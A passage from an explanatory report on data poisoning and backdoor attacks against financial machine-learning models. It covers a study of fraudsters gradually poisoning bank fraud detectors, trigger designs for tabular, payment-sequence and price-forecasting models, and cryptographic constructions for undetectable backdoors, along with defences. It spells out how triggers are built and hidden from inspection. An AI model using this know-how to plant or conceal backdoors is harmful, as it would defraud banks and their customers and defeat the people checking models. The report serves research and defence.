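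Even the conservative attacker escalated faster than the fraudster in the 5% example. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. The study therefore shows that a bank's detector can miss fairly rapid escalation, but it did not test a drift of a few per cent a week. The evidence on such slow drift still comes from the network experiments.

### How much of this was due to retraining

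Paladini and colleagues describe the detectors as gradually becoming accustomed to the attacker, but their results leave the size of this effect in doubt. Losses were similar whether the detectors were retrained weekly or every two weeks, although weekly retraining gives the attacker twice as many chances to influence them. The main exception was the neural network against an attacker with full knowledge, who took between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining, nearly double the amounts taken with retraining every two weeks.

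There were also very few poisoned rows. In the limited-knowledge attacks, the poisoning rate works out at 0.011% to 0.024%, or about 55 to 114 accepted frauds among nearly 476,000 transfers. So few rows can matter if they lie close together in a part of the table with little other data, but the attacker chose these rows to steal money, not for their effect on the model.

Another, faster feedback loop needs no retraining. An accepted fraud immediately becomes part of the customer's history and changes features such as the week's total or the average amount sent to a country. The next fraud can then look more ordinary to the unchanged model. Some of the growth in theft also came from the attacker's plan to ask for more each round.

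A detector that the bank never retrained would have separated these effects, but the experiment did not include one. The losses are good evidence that a careful fraudster who controls several accounts can steal a great deal before a detector stops him, but weaker evidence that poisoning, rather than repeated evasion, was responsible.

### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the bank trains the detector on simulated frauds of this kind before an attacker attempts real ones. The bank takes random genuine transfers and keeps the amount and time, which a careful fraudster would imitate. It replaces the details he cannot easily imitate, such as the receiving account, the network address and the login session. It then runs these simulated frauds through the current detector. The bank labels the ones the detector misses as fraud, substitutes them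 for the original transfers in the training data, and retrains the detector. It repeats this procedure at every retraining. Depending on the model, simulated cases made up between 10% and 50% of the fraud examples.

The defence worked well against attackers with limited knowledge. The detectors protected between 76% and 100% of victims. XGBoost improved most, with losses of at most €3,270, compared with at least €117,000 before. Losses for the random forest fell to between zero and about €30,000, while those for the neural network were still up to €164,000. Active learning improved least, and in one setting the attacker stole 32% more than before.

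When the attacker had full knowledge and also knew about the defence, losses fell by 18% to 84%, but the detectors still caught almost nothing. In one test against XGBoost, the attacker found no transfer that would pass.

With the defence in place, false alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. A detector that wrongly flagged 5,000 of every 100,000 honest transfers, a typical rate in this study, would then flag between about 5,700 and 9,100. A bank would have to weigh the extra checks and delayed payments for honest customers against losses from an attack it may never face.

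Most of the benefit came from stopping the first transfer. Once a transfer got past the detector, the defence was much less effective at catching the later, larger ones. In several settings the amount stolen grew faster each week than it had without the defence, though from a much smaller base. Paladini and colleagues suggest that their simulated follow-up frauds were too general to resemble what the attacker does at that stage.

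Two existing defences did not help consistently. One removes unusual rows before training, but the attacker designs these frauds to resemble the victim's own payments. The other trains the neural network on slightly distorted inputs, a method from image recognition. Against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, that network lost 13% more than the undefended one.

The new defence requires the bank to start from data it knows to be clean and to have a good idea of how the attacker operates. Paladini and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence, and they leave it to later research to study attackers who change their methods in response to it.

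### What the attacker has to have

Some of the study's assumptions are realistic. Banks retrain their detectors, and criminals use malware to watch accounts and make transfers from them. Controlling thirty accounts for two months is harder, but organised groups might manage it.

The attacker also needs real bank transfers to train the surrogate. Paladini and colleagues concede that these are hard to obtain because banks do not publish them. In their simulation, the attacker used transfers from 2012 and 2013 from the same bank as the target. A criminal with another bank's data, or with invented data, would have a less accurate surrogate and would probably trigger more flags.

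The assumption that most favours the attacker is that customers never notice missing money. In the simulation, a theft ends only when the detector flags a transfer, but real customers notice at least some of the time. If banks blocked accounts as fast as they block most compromised cards, within about ten days of the first fraud, the fraudster in the 5% example would get through one or two retrainings and raise the cut-off to €1,050 or €1,102.50. The customer's complaint would also lead the bank to label his payments as fraud, which would give the detector correct examples of his method to train on.

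Gradual manipulation is therefore more plausible where nobody has a reason to complain. People who move criminal money through their own accounts will not report the payments, and neither will customers who build up a record of normal use before running up debts they do not intend to repay. The Milan experiment did not cover these cases, because its victims were all ordinary customers whose accounts had been taken over.

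Most of the closely related work comes from the same university. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's 2021–22 thesis, predates the article, and Biarese's 2022–23 thesis also covers attacks against fraud detectors. A thesis by Lunghi presents FRAUD-RLA, an attack on card-fraud detectors that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to find fraudulent payments that succeed even when the attacker knows little about the system. This reduces the need for a surrogate trained on stolen bank data, but FRAUD-RLA is an evasion attack, aimed at getting payments past a detector. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Milan experiment using another bank's data, or using a detector that is never retrained as a comparison.

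## Backdoors in models of tables, transaction sequences and price series

The attacker in the Milan experiment had to make every theft look like a payment his victim might have made. A backdoor would make this unnecessary, because its trigger works even if the rest of the input looks suspicious.

### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a bank's training table holds 50,000 past loans and an insider adds 100 false ones, or 0.2% of the new table. Each false row describes the kind of applicant who defaults 40% of the time, but is labelled "repaid". All 100 false loans are for exactly £7,310, an amount that no genuine loan in the table has.

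Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of the penalties for all rows. For a row labelled "repaid", a common penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the default probability that the model predicts. If the model ignores the exact amount and predicts 40% for the false rows, each has a penalty of −ln(0.6) = 0.51, which makes 51 in total. If it predicts 1% whenever the amount is £7,310, their total penalty is about 1. The penalties for the genuine rows are the same either way, because none of them is for £7,310. The exception lowers the overall penalty, so training favours a model that includes it, and a weak applicant who later asks for £7,310 gets the loan.

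In general, training on a table with a backdoor minimises

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean rows + Σ L(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned rows,

where f is the model, L the penalty for one row, and y the true label. T(x) is a row with the trigger inserted, and t is the answer the attacker wants. When the poisoned rows resemble clean ones, as in the score band with the invented loans, the two sums pull the model in different directions. A trigger removes most of that conflict. Rose and colleagues found that the easiest groups to attack are those a model can get wrong while still fitting everyone else, and a trigger creates such a group artificially.

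A decision tree can isolate the false loans by testing whether the amount is above £7,309 and whether it is below £7,311. But many tree programs let the modeller set a minimum number of rows for each end point. With a minimum of 170, the tree would have to group the 100 false loans with at least 70 genuine ones, whose defaults would raise the predicted risk.

### What a table allows

Much of the research on backdoors uses images, where an attacker can change many pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Tables allow fewer such changes, because a category such as an occupation or a city can only be replaced with a different one. Models often represent a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so a value of 0.3, or two 1s in the same row, would be an obvious error.

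Columns also depend on each other. The vehicle-insurance table that Kühlem and colleagues used records a driver's age both as a number and as a band, and it also records the months of the accident and the claim. These values have to be consistent in a false row.

Applicants also cannot fake certain values. Kühlem and colleagues point out that a person can slightly misstate their weight or height, but a false age can void a health-insurance contract, and an insurer can easily check a car's weight. The attacker therefore has to decide in advance who will use the backdoor and choose a trigger those people can present.

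Some features of tables suit an attacker. A rare category works well as a trigger because few genuine rows contradict what the model learns about it from the false rows. Missing values can also work, and Kühlem and colleagues cite earlier work on health records that used a pattern of them as the trigger. Changes to a table are also harder to see than a strange patch on a photograph. Few people could tell by looking at a row of 60 loan features that someone had changed three of them. Researchers have no agreed measure of how noticeable such a change is.

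### Impossible values, common values and honest labels

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of trigger in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. They mainly attacked three neural networks built for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), then repeated the attacks on XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, and DeepFM, another neural network. One of their four public tables holds about 589,000 loans, and the others cover forests, particle physics and astronomy. The attacker they assume can alter the training table but does not know what kind of model the victim will train on it.

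An out-of-range trigger uses a value that never occurs in clean data. Pleiter and colleagues set it 10% of the column's range above the maximum, so if loans ran from £1,000 to £40,000, the trigger would be £43,900. With 3% of the rows poisoned, the attack success rate was close to 100% for almost any numerical column. At lower rates, a poor choice of column could require at least twenty times as many poisoned rows as a good one. Columns whose values cluster tightly tended to work better than columns with evenly spread values. A simple range check would find this kind of trigger.

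A trigger made of common values avoids that check. The researchers set the three columns that most influenced the predictions to their most frequent values, after confirming that no clean row had that combination. Each value is ordinary alone, so the model has to learn the combination, which took a poisoning rate of up to 3%. Triggers that used each column's minimum or maximum instead needed 0.4% or less in nearly every case, but extreme values are easier to spot. With the common-value trigger at 3% poisoning, the attack's success rate against DeepFM on the loan table ranged from 81% to 99% over five runs.

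In the attacks described so far, the attacker also changed the labels. A clean-label attack keeps the original labels and inserts the trigger only into rows that already have the label the attacker wants, such as loans that borrowers really repaid. This matters in finance because outsiders rarely control labels. However, the model is less likely to learn the trigger, because the other columns already partly predict the label. On the loan table, the attack needed about twice the poisoning rate of the version with changed labels. On the forest table, TabNet needed 121 poisoned rows instead of 37, and SAINT and XGBoost did not learn the trigger reliably. These tests used a single out-of-range value as the trigger, which an application form would probably reject, so they don't show that a clean-label attack would work with common values.

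Accuracy on clean data barely changed in most of the experiments. Two things weaken the results as evidence about lending. First, poisoning 3% of a table with 589,000 loans takes about 17,700 rows, far more than a borrower or a typical broker could supply. Second, some triggers would have worked without any poisoning. On the particle-physics table, the common-value trigger already made a clean model give the attacker's answer in most cases. In the loan data, setting the credit sub-grade to a particular value pushed a clean model towards one answer more than 90% of the time, so an applicant who could set that value would not need a backdoor. A backdoor's success rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate at which the same change fools a clean model.

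### A trigger that includes categories

Pleiter and colleagues placed their triggers in numerical columns. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, who had all worked on that study, found a way to include categories. They replace each category with a number based on how often it occurs:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1),

where c is the number of rows with that category and c_max is the number with the most common one. If a table has 600 tenants, 301 homeowners and 100 lodgers, the three categories become 0, 0.50 and 0.83. Small offsets separate categories that are equally common.

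Once every column is numerical, the attacker can train a surrogate model and use it to compute a single list of changes, one per column, that pushes rows towards the desired answer. The calculation penalises large changes and values far from the most common ones. The attacker applies the changes to a small share of the rows, gives those rows the desired label and converts the numbers back into categories, rounding to the nearest one. For example, adding 0.4 to the housing column would move a tenant from 0 to 0.4, which rounds to homeowner. The victim receives a table that looks normal and can train any model on it.

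Tajalli and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% on five tabular datasets, three of which contain information about people or payments. The table below gives attack success rates in per cent for TabNet and XGBoost. Each range covers attacks towards either of the two possible answers.

| Data | TabNet, 1% poisoned | TabNet, 10% poisoned | XGBoost, 1% poisoned | XGBoost, 10% poisoned |
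|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 82.6–97.4 | 98.2–98.4 | 98.5–99.1 | 99.9 |
| Bank marketing | 84.7–91.3 | 96.9–98.3 | 93.6–95.2 | 99.4–99.9 |
| Card payments | 99.7–100 | 86.1–99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The attack on XGBoost was the stricter test because the researchers computed the trigger on TabNet, treating the target's model type as unknown. XGBoost was still at least as vulnerable as TabNet in most cases. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean data stayed close to that of unpoisoned models.

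The attack also worked on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that trains a model automatically from an uploaded table. With 2% of the rows poisoned, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time or more on all five tables, and the service gave no warning. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data to compute the trigger from, the success rate stayed above 99% on the three large tables but fell to between 52% and 83% on the small bank-marketing table.

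CatBack's computed trigger was not always necessary. On the census table at 2% poisoning, it succeeded at least 93% of the time, while the common-value trigger from the earlier study succeeded less than 20% of the time. But against XGBoost, a trigger made of random values within the normal ranges succeeded 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.51% for CatBack.

About 99.8% of the payments in the card data are honest, so a 99.9% success rate at getting payments classified as honest means little unless every payment in the test was fraudulent. The reverse attack, which makes payments look fraudulent, gives a clearer result but is less useful to a thief. Most columns in that public table are also mathematical mixtures of the original features, made to protect privacy, so a cardholder could not set them one by one. On the census table, the poisoning changed how often values for race and family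 relationship occurred. These values are easy to alter in a database, but an applicant can't change them at will to trigger the backdoor.

Retraining sometimes weakened the attack. Tajalli and colleagues simulated concept drift by shifting a quarter of the columns in a quarter of the training rows and all the test rows, then retrained the models. TabNet's response to the trigger fell to 19% on the census table and 24% on the forest table, while SAINT's stayed at 99% and 92%. Regular retraining may therefore weaken a backdoor planted once, depending on the model, even though it helps an attacker who works gradually.

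### Two insurance tables with opposite results

Kühlem and colleagues, from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, ran a study that is closer to practice. They trained a gradient-boosted model and a neural network on each of two tables, one for predicting the cost of a person's health claims and one for detecting fraudulent car claims.

The researchers designed three false records for each table. Some features formed a fixed pattern, such as heart disease, the city of York and the job of accountant, while the others could vary. They tested each model on 20 new records that shared only the pattern, to find out whether it had learned the pattern or just memorised the record.

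On the health table, all three patterns worked after a few records were added, whether those records were identical copies or varied in everything except the pattern. Both kinds of model were vulnerable. One of the false records gave an age of 74 in a table where the highest real age is 64, so a range check would have caught it, but the other two had no out-of-range values.

The fraud models were much harder to manipulate. In most cases, it took at least 200 identical copies of a false claim, or 1.6% of the training rows, to make a model pass that claim. The most successful pattern included a Mercedes, a make that appeared only three times in the training data. Forty copies were enough to make the neural network pass that exact claim, but it took more than 200 for the pattern to work on other claims. Varying the copies to make them less conspicuous left the tree model almost unaffected. Only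 one pattern had any effect on the neural network, and it was still unreliable after 1,000 added records.

The attacks differed first in their goals. The health models predict an amount, so any reduction benefits the attacker, and halving the prediction counts as a success. An attack on the fraud models has to move a claim across a cut-off, and a shift that falls short gains nothing.

The health table has only 12 input columns, and some influential ones, such as the type of disease, contain rare values. The vehicle table has about 30, so a pattern has to include more columns to stand out, and many of them record facts about an accident that a claimant can't choose freely.

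Kühlem and colleagues also suggest that the fraud models' bias towards raising alarms protected them, and the training settings they report support this. Each fraudulent row had about 60 times the weight of an honest one in the tree model and 16 times in the neural network. If one real fraud reaches the same end point of a tree as the planted claims, about 60 planted claims are needed to outweigh it.

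Model size also affected how easy the models were to attack. The health network had 52,291 adjustable parameters and the fraud network only 701. Enlarging the fraud network to 43,001 parameters made it slightly easier to attack, and a much more complex version of the fraud tree model was far easier to attack than the original. That version allowed end points with as few as 20 rows, while the original required at least 170, which would make a small group of planted claims easier to isolate. But the researchers changed several settings at once, so it is unclear which one was responsible. Shrinking the health models made the tree model more robust but not the network.

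The researchers conclude that outsiders pose a relatively low risk to models that an insurer uses internally, but that insiders with access to the data and models could carry out such attacks fairly easily. An outsider has to get records into a protected table and then find real customers who match the pattern. Few people are accountants in York with heart disease, so a broker would probably have to plant several backdoors to make much money. The quality of the data also suggests that the risk from outsiders is low. The attack worked on the health table, whose origin Kühlem and colleagues could not trace, but mostly failed on the vehicle table, which appears to come from a real insurer.

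### Rare shops in a payment history

A customer's payment history gives an attacker a more practical trigger. Each card payment carries a merchant category code, which identifies the type of business, and a customer can add a code to the history by buying something. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) tests such triggers on three public datasets of bank customers. The models read the sequence of codes and predict whether a customer will leave the bank, which of two age groups they belong to, or whether they are married.

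The researchers took 10% of the training histories, added one or two codes to the end of each and reversed its label. In the data on customers leaving, one or two rare codes were enough for a working trigger, whereas it took four or five popular ones. On one dataset, a model that reads payments in order responded only when the trigger came at the very end, so the attacker would have to make the purchase just before the bank ran the model. In some runs the models did not learn the trigger.

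A second method also uses poisoned histories, but it changes only a small part of a clean model that has already been trained. Neural networks represent each merchant code as a list of numbers. Ermilova and colleagues added two rare codes to the ends of the poisoned histories and continued training the model on them, updating only the numbers for those two codes. Customers who had never used the codes therefore received exactly the same predictions as before. The researchers measured success by how often the model gave the opposite of the true answer when the trigger was present. A model unaffected by the trigger would do so roughly 35% to 45% of the time through its ordinary mistakes. On the marital-status data, which had by far the most customers, the edited models did so 82% to 86% of the time. On the other two datasets the figure ranged from 41% to 76%, and for some models the trigger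 had little or no effect.

The third design contains a detector that looks for the trigger and switches between a part of the model that answers normally and a part meant to reverse the answer. The detector was correct about 99% of the time, and the second part reversed the answer in 95% to almost 100% of triggered cases. On ordinary customers, the model agreed with a separately trained clean model only 71% to 89% of the time, although Ermilova and colleagues present the design as well concealed. Someone who inspected the model's structure would also see the additional parts. Both this design and the edited model require control of the model. An attacker with that control can hide a backdoor better using other methods, some of which have a mathematical guarantee of concealment.

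The clean models in this study were right only 55% to 64% of the time on data where guessing would give about 50%, so a bank would be unlikely to base decisions on them. None of the three tasks involved lending or fraud, and a customer could not poison one history in ten with a reversed label. The study shows that a trigger in a payment history can be as simple as an unusual purchase, but it does not show that the method would work on a good credit model.

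### Forecasts and market data

A forecasting model for trading predicts the next prices from a series of past ones. A backdoor would make it predict a particular movement whenever a certain pattern appeared in recent prices. An attacker who could make a fund's model forecast a rise could buy first and then sell to the fund at a higher price.

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series at once. The attacker picks moments in the training history, inserts a trigger four time steps long at each one, and overwrites the next seven steps with the movement the model should learn to predict. A small neural network, trained against a surrogate forecaster, shapes the trigger to resemble the surrounding data. In the main tests, the attacker chose 3% of the moments in 30% of the series. Each chosen moment changes eleven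 steps, so the share of altered values in those series can be well above 3%.

On one set of road-traffic data, the forecasts of three clean models differed from the attacker's pattern by an average of 35.6. When the models were backdoored and the trigger was present, the difference fell to 17.5. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned models' forecasts were about as close to real traffic, with an average error of 18.2, up from 17.3 before the attack. A randomly generated trigger reduced the difference from the attacker's pattern to 22.0, so most of the effect did not depend on the trigger's elaborate design.

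Lin and colleagues mention stock prediction as a possible target, but their tests used traffic, weather and electricity-transformer readings. With market prices, many firms keep copies of the same history, so a comparison with another vendor's data could expose an altered copy. To present the trigger, the attacker would have to tamper with the live data feed or trade heavily enough to shape the price for several steps in a row while other traders' orders disturb the pattern. However, Lin and colleagues found that the moments a clean model forecast worst were the easiest to poison, which might favour the attacker because prices are hard to forecast.

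Later papers extend the method but do not test that question. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) lets the attacker choose where in the forecast the false movement appears. It assumes the attacker has full access to the training data but no knowledge of the model. *BadTime* (2025) attacks forecasts of up to 720 steps, compared with 12 for earlier methods, and cites finance as a reason for studying long forecasts. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), the *BadTime* attack requires full control of the training process, which makes it less practical than an attack through the data alone.

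The experiment closest to trading concerns option prices. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to price a down-and-out put. This option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, but it lapses if the market price falls to a set barrier. Banks can calculate such prices with conventional methods, but a network is much faster for complicated contracts. The network's five inputs were the barrier, the fixed selling price, the time to expiry, the volatility (how much the asset's price fluctuates) and the interest rate.

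Li and colleagues added 2,000 option-pricing examples to a training set of 200,000 correct ones. The added examples were priced 50% too high and all fell within one narrow range of the five inputs. Random sampling would put only a few of the correct examples in that range, so almost all the examples there had false prices. After training, the network priced 97% of new options in the range at 1.4 to 1.6 times their true value. An attacker could sell such options to the bank for far more than they were worth.

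The false prices also affected the network's output for neighbouring cases and raised its mean squared error on clean data by 30%. When the researchers surrounded the false examples with 8,000 correct ones, the increase shrank to 2.6% and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The poisoning rate was then about 5%. They describe this surrounding layer as necessary, but in a second test with a different range of volatility, it lowered the attack's success rate from 95% to 85% and increased the error on clean data.

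This trigger is a state of the market, so nobody has to submit an unusual form. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could wait until the other inputs fell within the trigger range, then place fake bids to push the volatility into it. In the main test, the range covered interest rates of 4.5% to 5.5% and volatility of roughly 16% to 26%, neither of which is unusual. Where the bank negotiates its contracts individually, the attacker could also propose the barrier, the selling price and the expiry date. Planting the false examples would be harder, because the bank generates the training prices with its own software and can recalculate any of them. The attacker would again probably be an insider or an intruder with the same access.

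## Models trained by a supplier or jointly with other firms

A supplier that trains a model for a bank has an insider's access and can plant a backdoor without adding false rows to the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some kinds of model the bank could not find such a backdoor even if it examined every number in the model file. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

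### The outsourced loan model

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on held-out applications and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has built the model so that a slight change to any application reverses the decision. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which might tell a refused applicant to ask for £7,312.46 instead of £7,300.

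Goldwasser and colleagues define such a backdoor through two procedures. The first, Backdoor, takes the training data and returns a classifier h′ and a secret key k. The second, Activate, takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′ that is close to x and satisfies

h′(x′) = −h′(x),

where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. The £7,310 trigger in the earlier example worked only for the kind of applicant the false rows described, whereas this backdoor is meant to work for everyone.

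A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell noticeably better than chance whether a model came from Backdoor or from an honest training procedure. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of a size n, called the security parameter. An advantage over chance is too small to be noticeable if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power as n grows.

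What the tester can see matters a great deal. A black-box tester can only submit applications and read the decisions. A white-box tester has the complete model, with all its weights, and the training data. (In the threat models described earlier, the same two terms referred to the attacker's knowledge.)

### A signature hidden in the application

The first construction works for any model but hides the backdoor only from black-box testers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check with the matching public key.

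The supplier divides each application into three parts, x = (w, y, s). Most of the application is w, a single bit y gives the decision the applicant wants, and s is the space for a signature, for example in the last digits of several numbers. The supplier then adds a checking step to an ordinary model h:

h′(w, y, s) = the decision given by y, if s is a valid signature of (w, y);
h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s) otherwise.

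To activate the backdoor, the supplier signs (w, y) with the secret key and writes the signature into s. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the model's accuracy on them stays the same. A black-box tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which h and h′ differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Each signature is valid for only one application, so a customer who buys a signature cannot resell the method.

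A white-box tester has a much easier task. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking step, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it as easy to find by inspecting the weights. A bank expecting a file of decision trees would find something else attached to it. But the bank never sees the file if the supplier runs the model on its own server and returns only scores.

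A loan form may also be too short for a secure signature. In a simplified version of the construction, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a 2,048-bit secret and assume that the input is much longer. An amount in pounds and pence up to £40,000 has four million possible values, or about 22 bits. A tester could find a secret that short by submitting every possible amount for one refused applicant.

Free text offers more space to hide a secret signature. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority whose supplier hides the signature in the spelling of an address, such as whether the filer abbreviates "Street". The authority can erase the signature by converting all addresses to one format before scoring them.

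### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor from white-box testers too, but it works only for particular training methods. The main one is called random Fourier features. It draws m lists of random weights, g₁ to gₘ, and never adjusts them. Each list turns an application into one feature, the cosine of a weighted sum of its values. Training fits only the output weights, v₁ to vₘ, and the finished model is

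h(x) = sign of Σ vᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the weighted sum and bᵢ is a random shift.

A dishonest supplier follows this method exactly, on the correct data, except when drawing the random weights. It first picks a secret key k, which is a list of small changes to a few of the inputs. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application therefore moves every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn, and half a turn reverses a cosine's sign:

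cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + k⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

For example, a feature at 0.1 of a turn has a cosine of 0.81. If the key moves it by 3.5 turns, the cosine becomes −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, which turns a refusal into an approval or the reverse.

The tampered weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. The proof shows that a test able to tell them apart could also solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that earlier work had shown to be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard, but new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers depend on the assumption that they are. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for a simple neural network with random first-layer weights. This version relies on a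 different conjecture, that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. If these assumptions hold, statistical scans for backdoors cannot detect either version.

Anyone who sees one application before and after the backdoor is activated can steal the key. Activation always adds the same k, so subtracting the original application from the changed one gives k, which works on any other application.

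### A working version

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the second construction with standard Python libraries and no special cryptographic software. Their main test used 64 inputs, 1,200 random features and 6,000 training rows. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, and a clean one was right 68.4% of the time. The key reversed 86.9% of decisions with the initial settings and at least 99.8% after the researchers drew the random weights more precisely. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no significant difference from a clean model.

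Those tests are weaker evidence than the proof, because a more specialised test might have succeeded. Collins and colleagues also chose model sizes that were convenient to compute, up to 128 inputs, and say it has not been shown that these are large enough to make the lattice problems hard. They add that the attacker runs a risk if the bank logs applications, because the same change may appear repeatedly in otherwise unrelated ones.

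Another result in their paper makes the backdoor look less valuable. When they added a random false key instead of the real one, 48.9% of decisions still changed. The real key makes the result more certain, but an applicant without it could expect to reverse a refusal after about two random changes of that size, if the bank allowed repeated attempts. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a similar criticism of the original construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They note that its inventors never showed that changing a decision is harder for outsiders than for the key holder, and that an outsider can in fact do better without the key.

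### How far the proofs reach

The white-box proofs from 2022 do not cover gradient-boosted trees, which are common in banking, or ordinary neural networks in which every layer is trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, so the tester has a clear idea of what an honest model looks like. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. The 2022 proofs therefore do not rule out finding a backdoor in a tree model by inspection, but the bank has no guarantee that inspection will succeed.

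The method also suits some inputs better than others because, as Collins and colleagues note, the altered input must still be meaningful after the key is added. An income can rise by £40, but a change of 0.3 in an occupation category has no meaning. A bank may also detect a changed age by checking the applicant's passport.

Later papers extend the theory to other neural networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it works as before but its code no longer reveals how. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the models without backdoors in that paper must contain obfuscated code. They also mention a 2026 result, based on the hardness of sparse PCA, for image classifiers that have already been trained.

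Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor, which works in deep networks, gives two very different inputs almost the same output, which could let a fraudulent record pass as an honest one. No test can reliably detect the backdoor, however much computing power the tester has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently produce such pairs of inputs.

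The proof requires a fixed first layer that compresses n inputs into a much smaller number, m, of random combinations. The best possible test then has an advantage over guessing of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Limiting that advantage to 10% would require about 100 inputs per combination. A loan table with 60 columns has too few inputs, but a model that reads images or long documents might have enough.

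### Why further training may not help

A bank probably could not erase a backdoor built with the signature construction by continuing to train the model on the bank's own data. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. On ordinary applications, the checking step always rejects the signature, and it would still do so after small changes to its weights. Those changes therefore have no effect on the error, so training does not alter the weights.

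Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that a supplier can make any neural network immune to this kind of training. The supplier puts three identical copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Since no single weight affects the error, training changes nothing. An attentive engineer would find that odd, since new data normally changes a model at least a little. A supplier can avoid this suspicion by protecting only the signature check, so that the rest of the model still learns.

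Collins and colleagues did not test whether the random-features backdoor survives further training of all the weights, and the question remains open. But the backdoor survives if the bank refits only the output weights, which is how the method normally works. The proof holds for any procedure for fitting those weights, provided that it leaves few applications very close to the decision boundary. A bank that refits them every month, even on clean data, would keep the backdoor. To remove it, the bank would have to draw new random weights and train again.

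### Verified training

A customer could require the supplier to prove that it trained the model as agreed, by running the specified program on the specified data. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let a customer confirm the result of a long computation with much less work than repeating it.

That is not enough to stop the random-features attack, because the supplier ran the right program on the right data and tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to prevent this tampering. The bank can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

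Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. A more serious limit is that the bank has to specify the training method in advance. This is realistic when it is only renting computers, but many banks hire a supplier because they lack the expertise to choose a method. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future research. A proof of correct training also does not show that the data was free of tampering, so a supplier that provides the data could still poison it.

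### Adding noise when the model is used

Their other proposal is to leave the model unchanged but change how the bank uses it. The bank makes many copies of each application, adds different random noise to each copy, runs them all through the model, and averages the scores. If a backdoor depends on a precise small change to the application, the noise masks that change.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if scores lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the averaged scores of two applications a distance r apart differ by at most about 3.84 r/σ. To keep the difference below 0.25, σ has to be about 15 times r. If the backdoor changes the loan amount by £10, σ has to be about £154, which hardly matters for a loan of £7,300. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the supplier's model. The bank can then test whether the averaged scores are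 still accurate enough. The paper proves their accuracy only for cases where the true risk changes smoothly with the inputs.

The standard bound used in the paper implies that about 1,060 runs are enough to estimate the averaged score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. A lender has time for that many runs on a loan application, but it would be harder for a payment-fraud model that has to respond within 120 milliseconds.

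The main weakness is that the bank must know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are. A supplier who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or protect the hidden signature from the noise with an error-correcting code. If the supplier forces the bank to add enough noise, the averaged model becomes useless for honest applicants too.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add a more basic objection. A supplier that wants to favour a particular person can build the model to give the wrong answer for every application similar to that person's. The noisy copies then all receive the wrong answer, so the average of their answers is also wrong.

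### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model at random points, most of them far from the suspicious application. The supplier cannot have corrupted the model's outputs at most of these points, because the model would then have failed an ordinary accuracy test.

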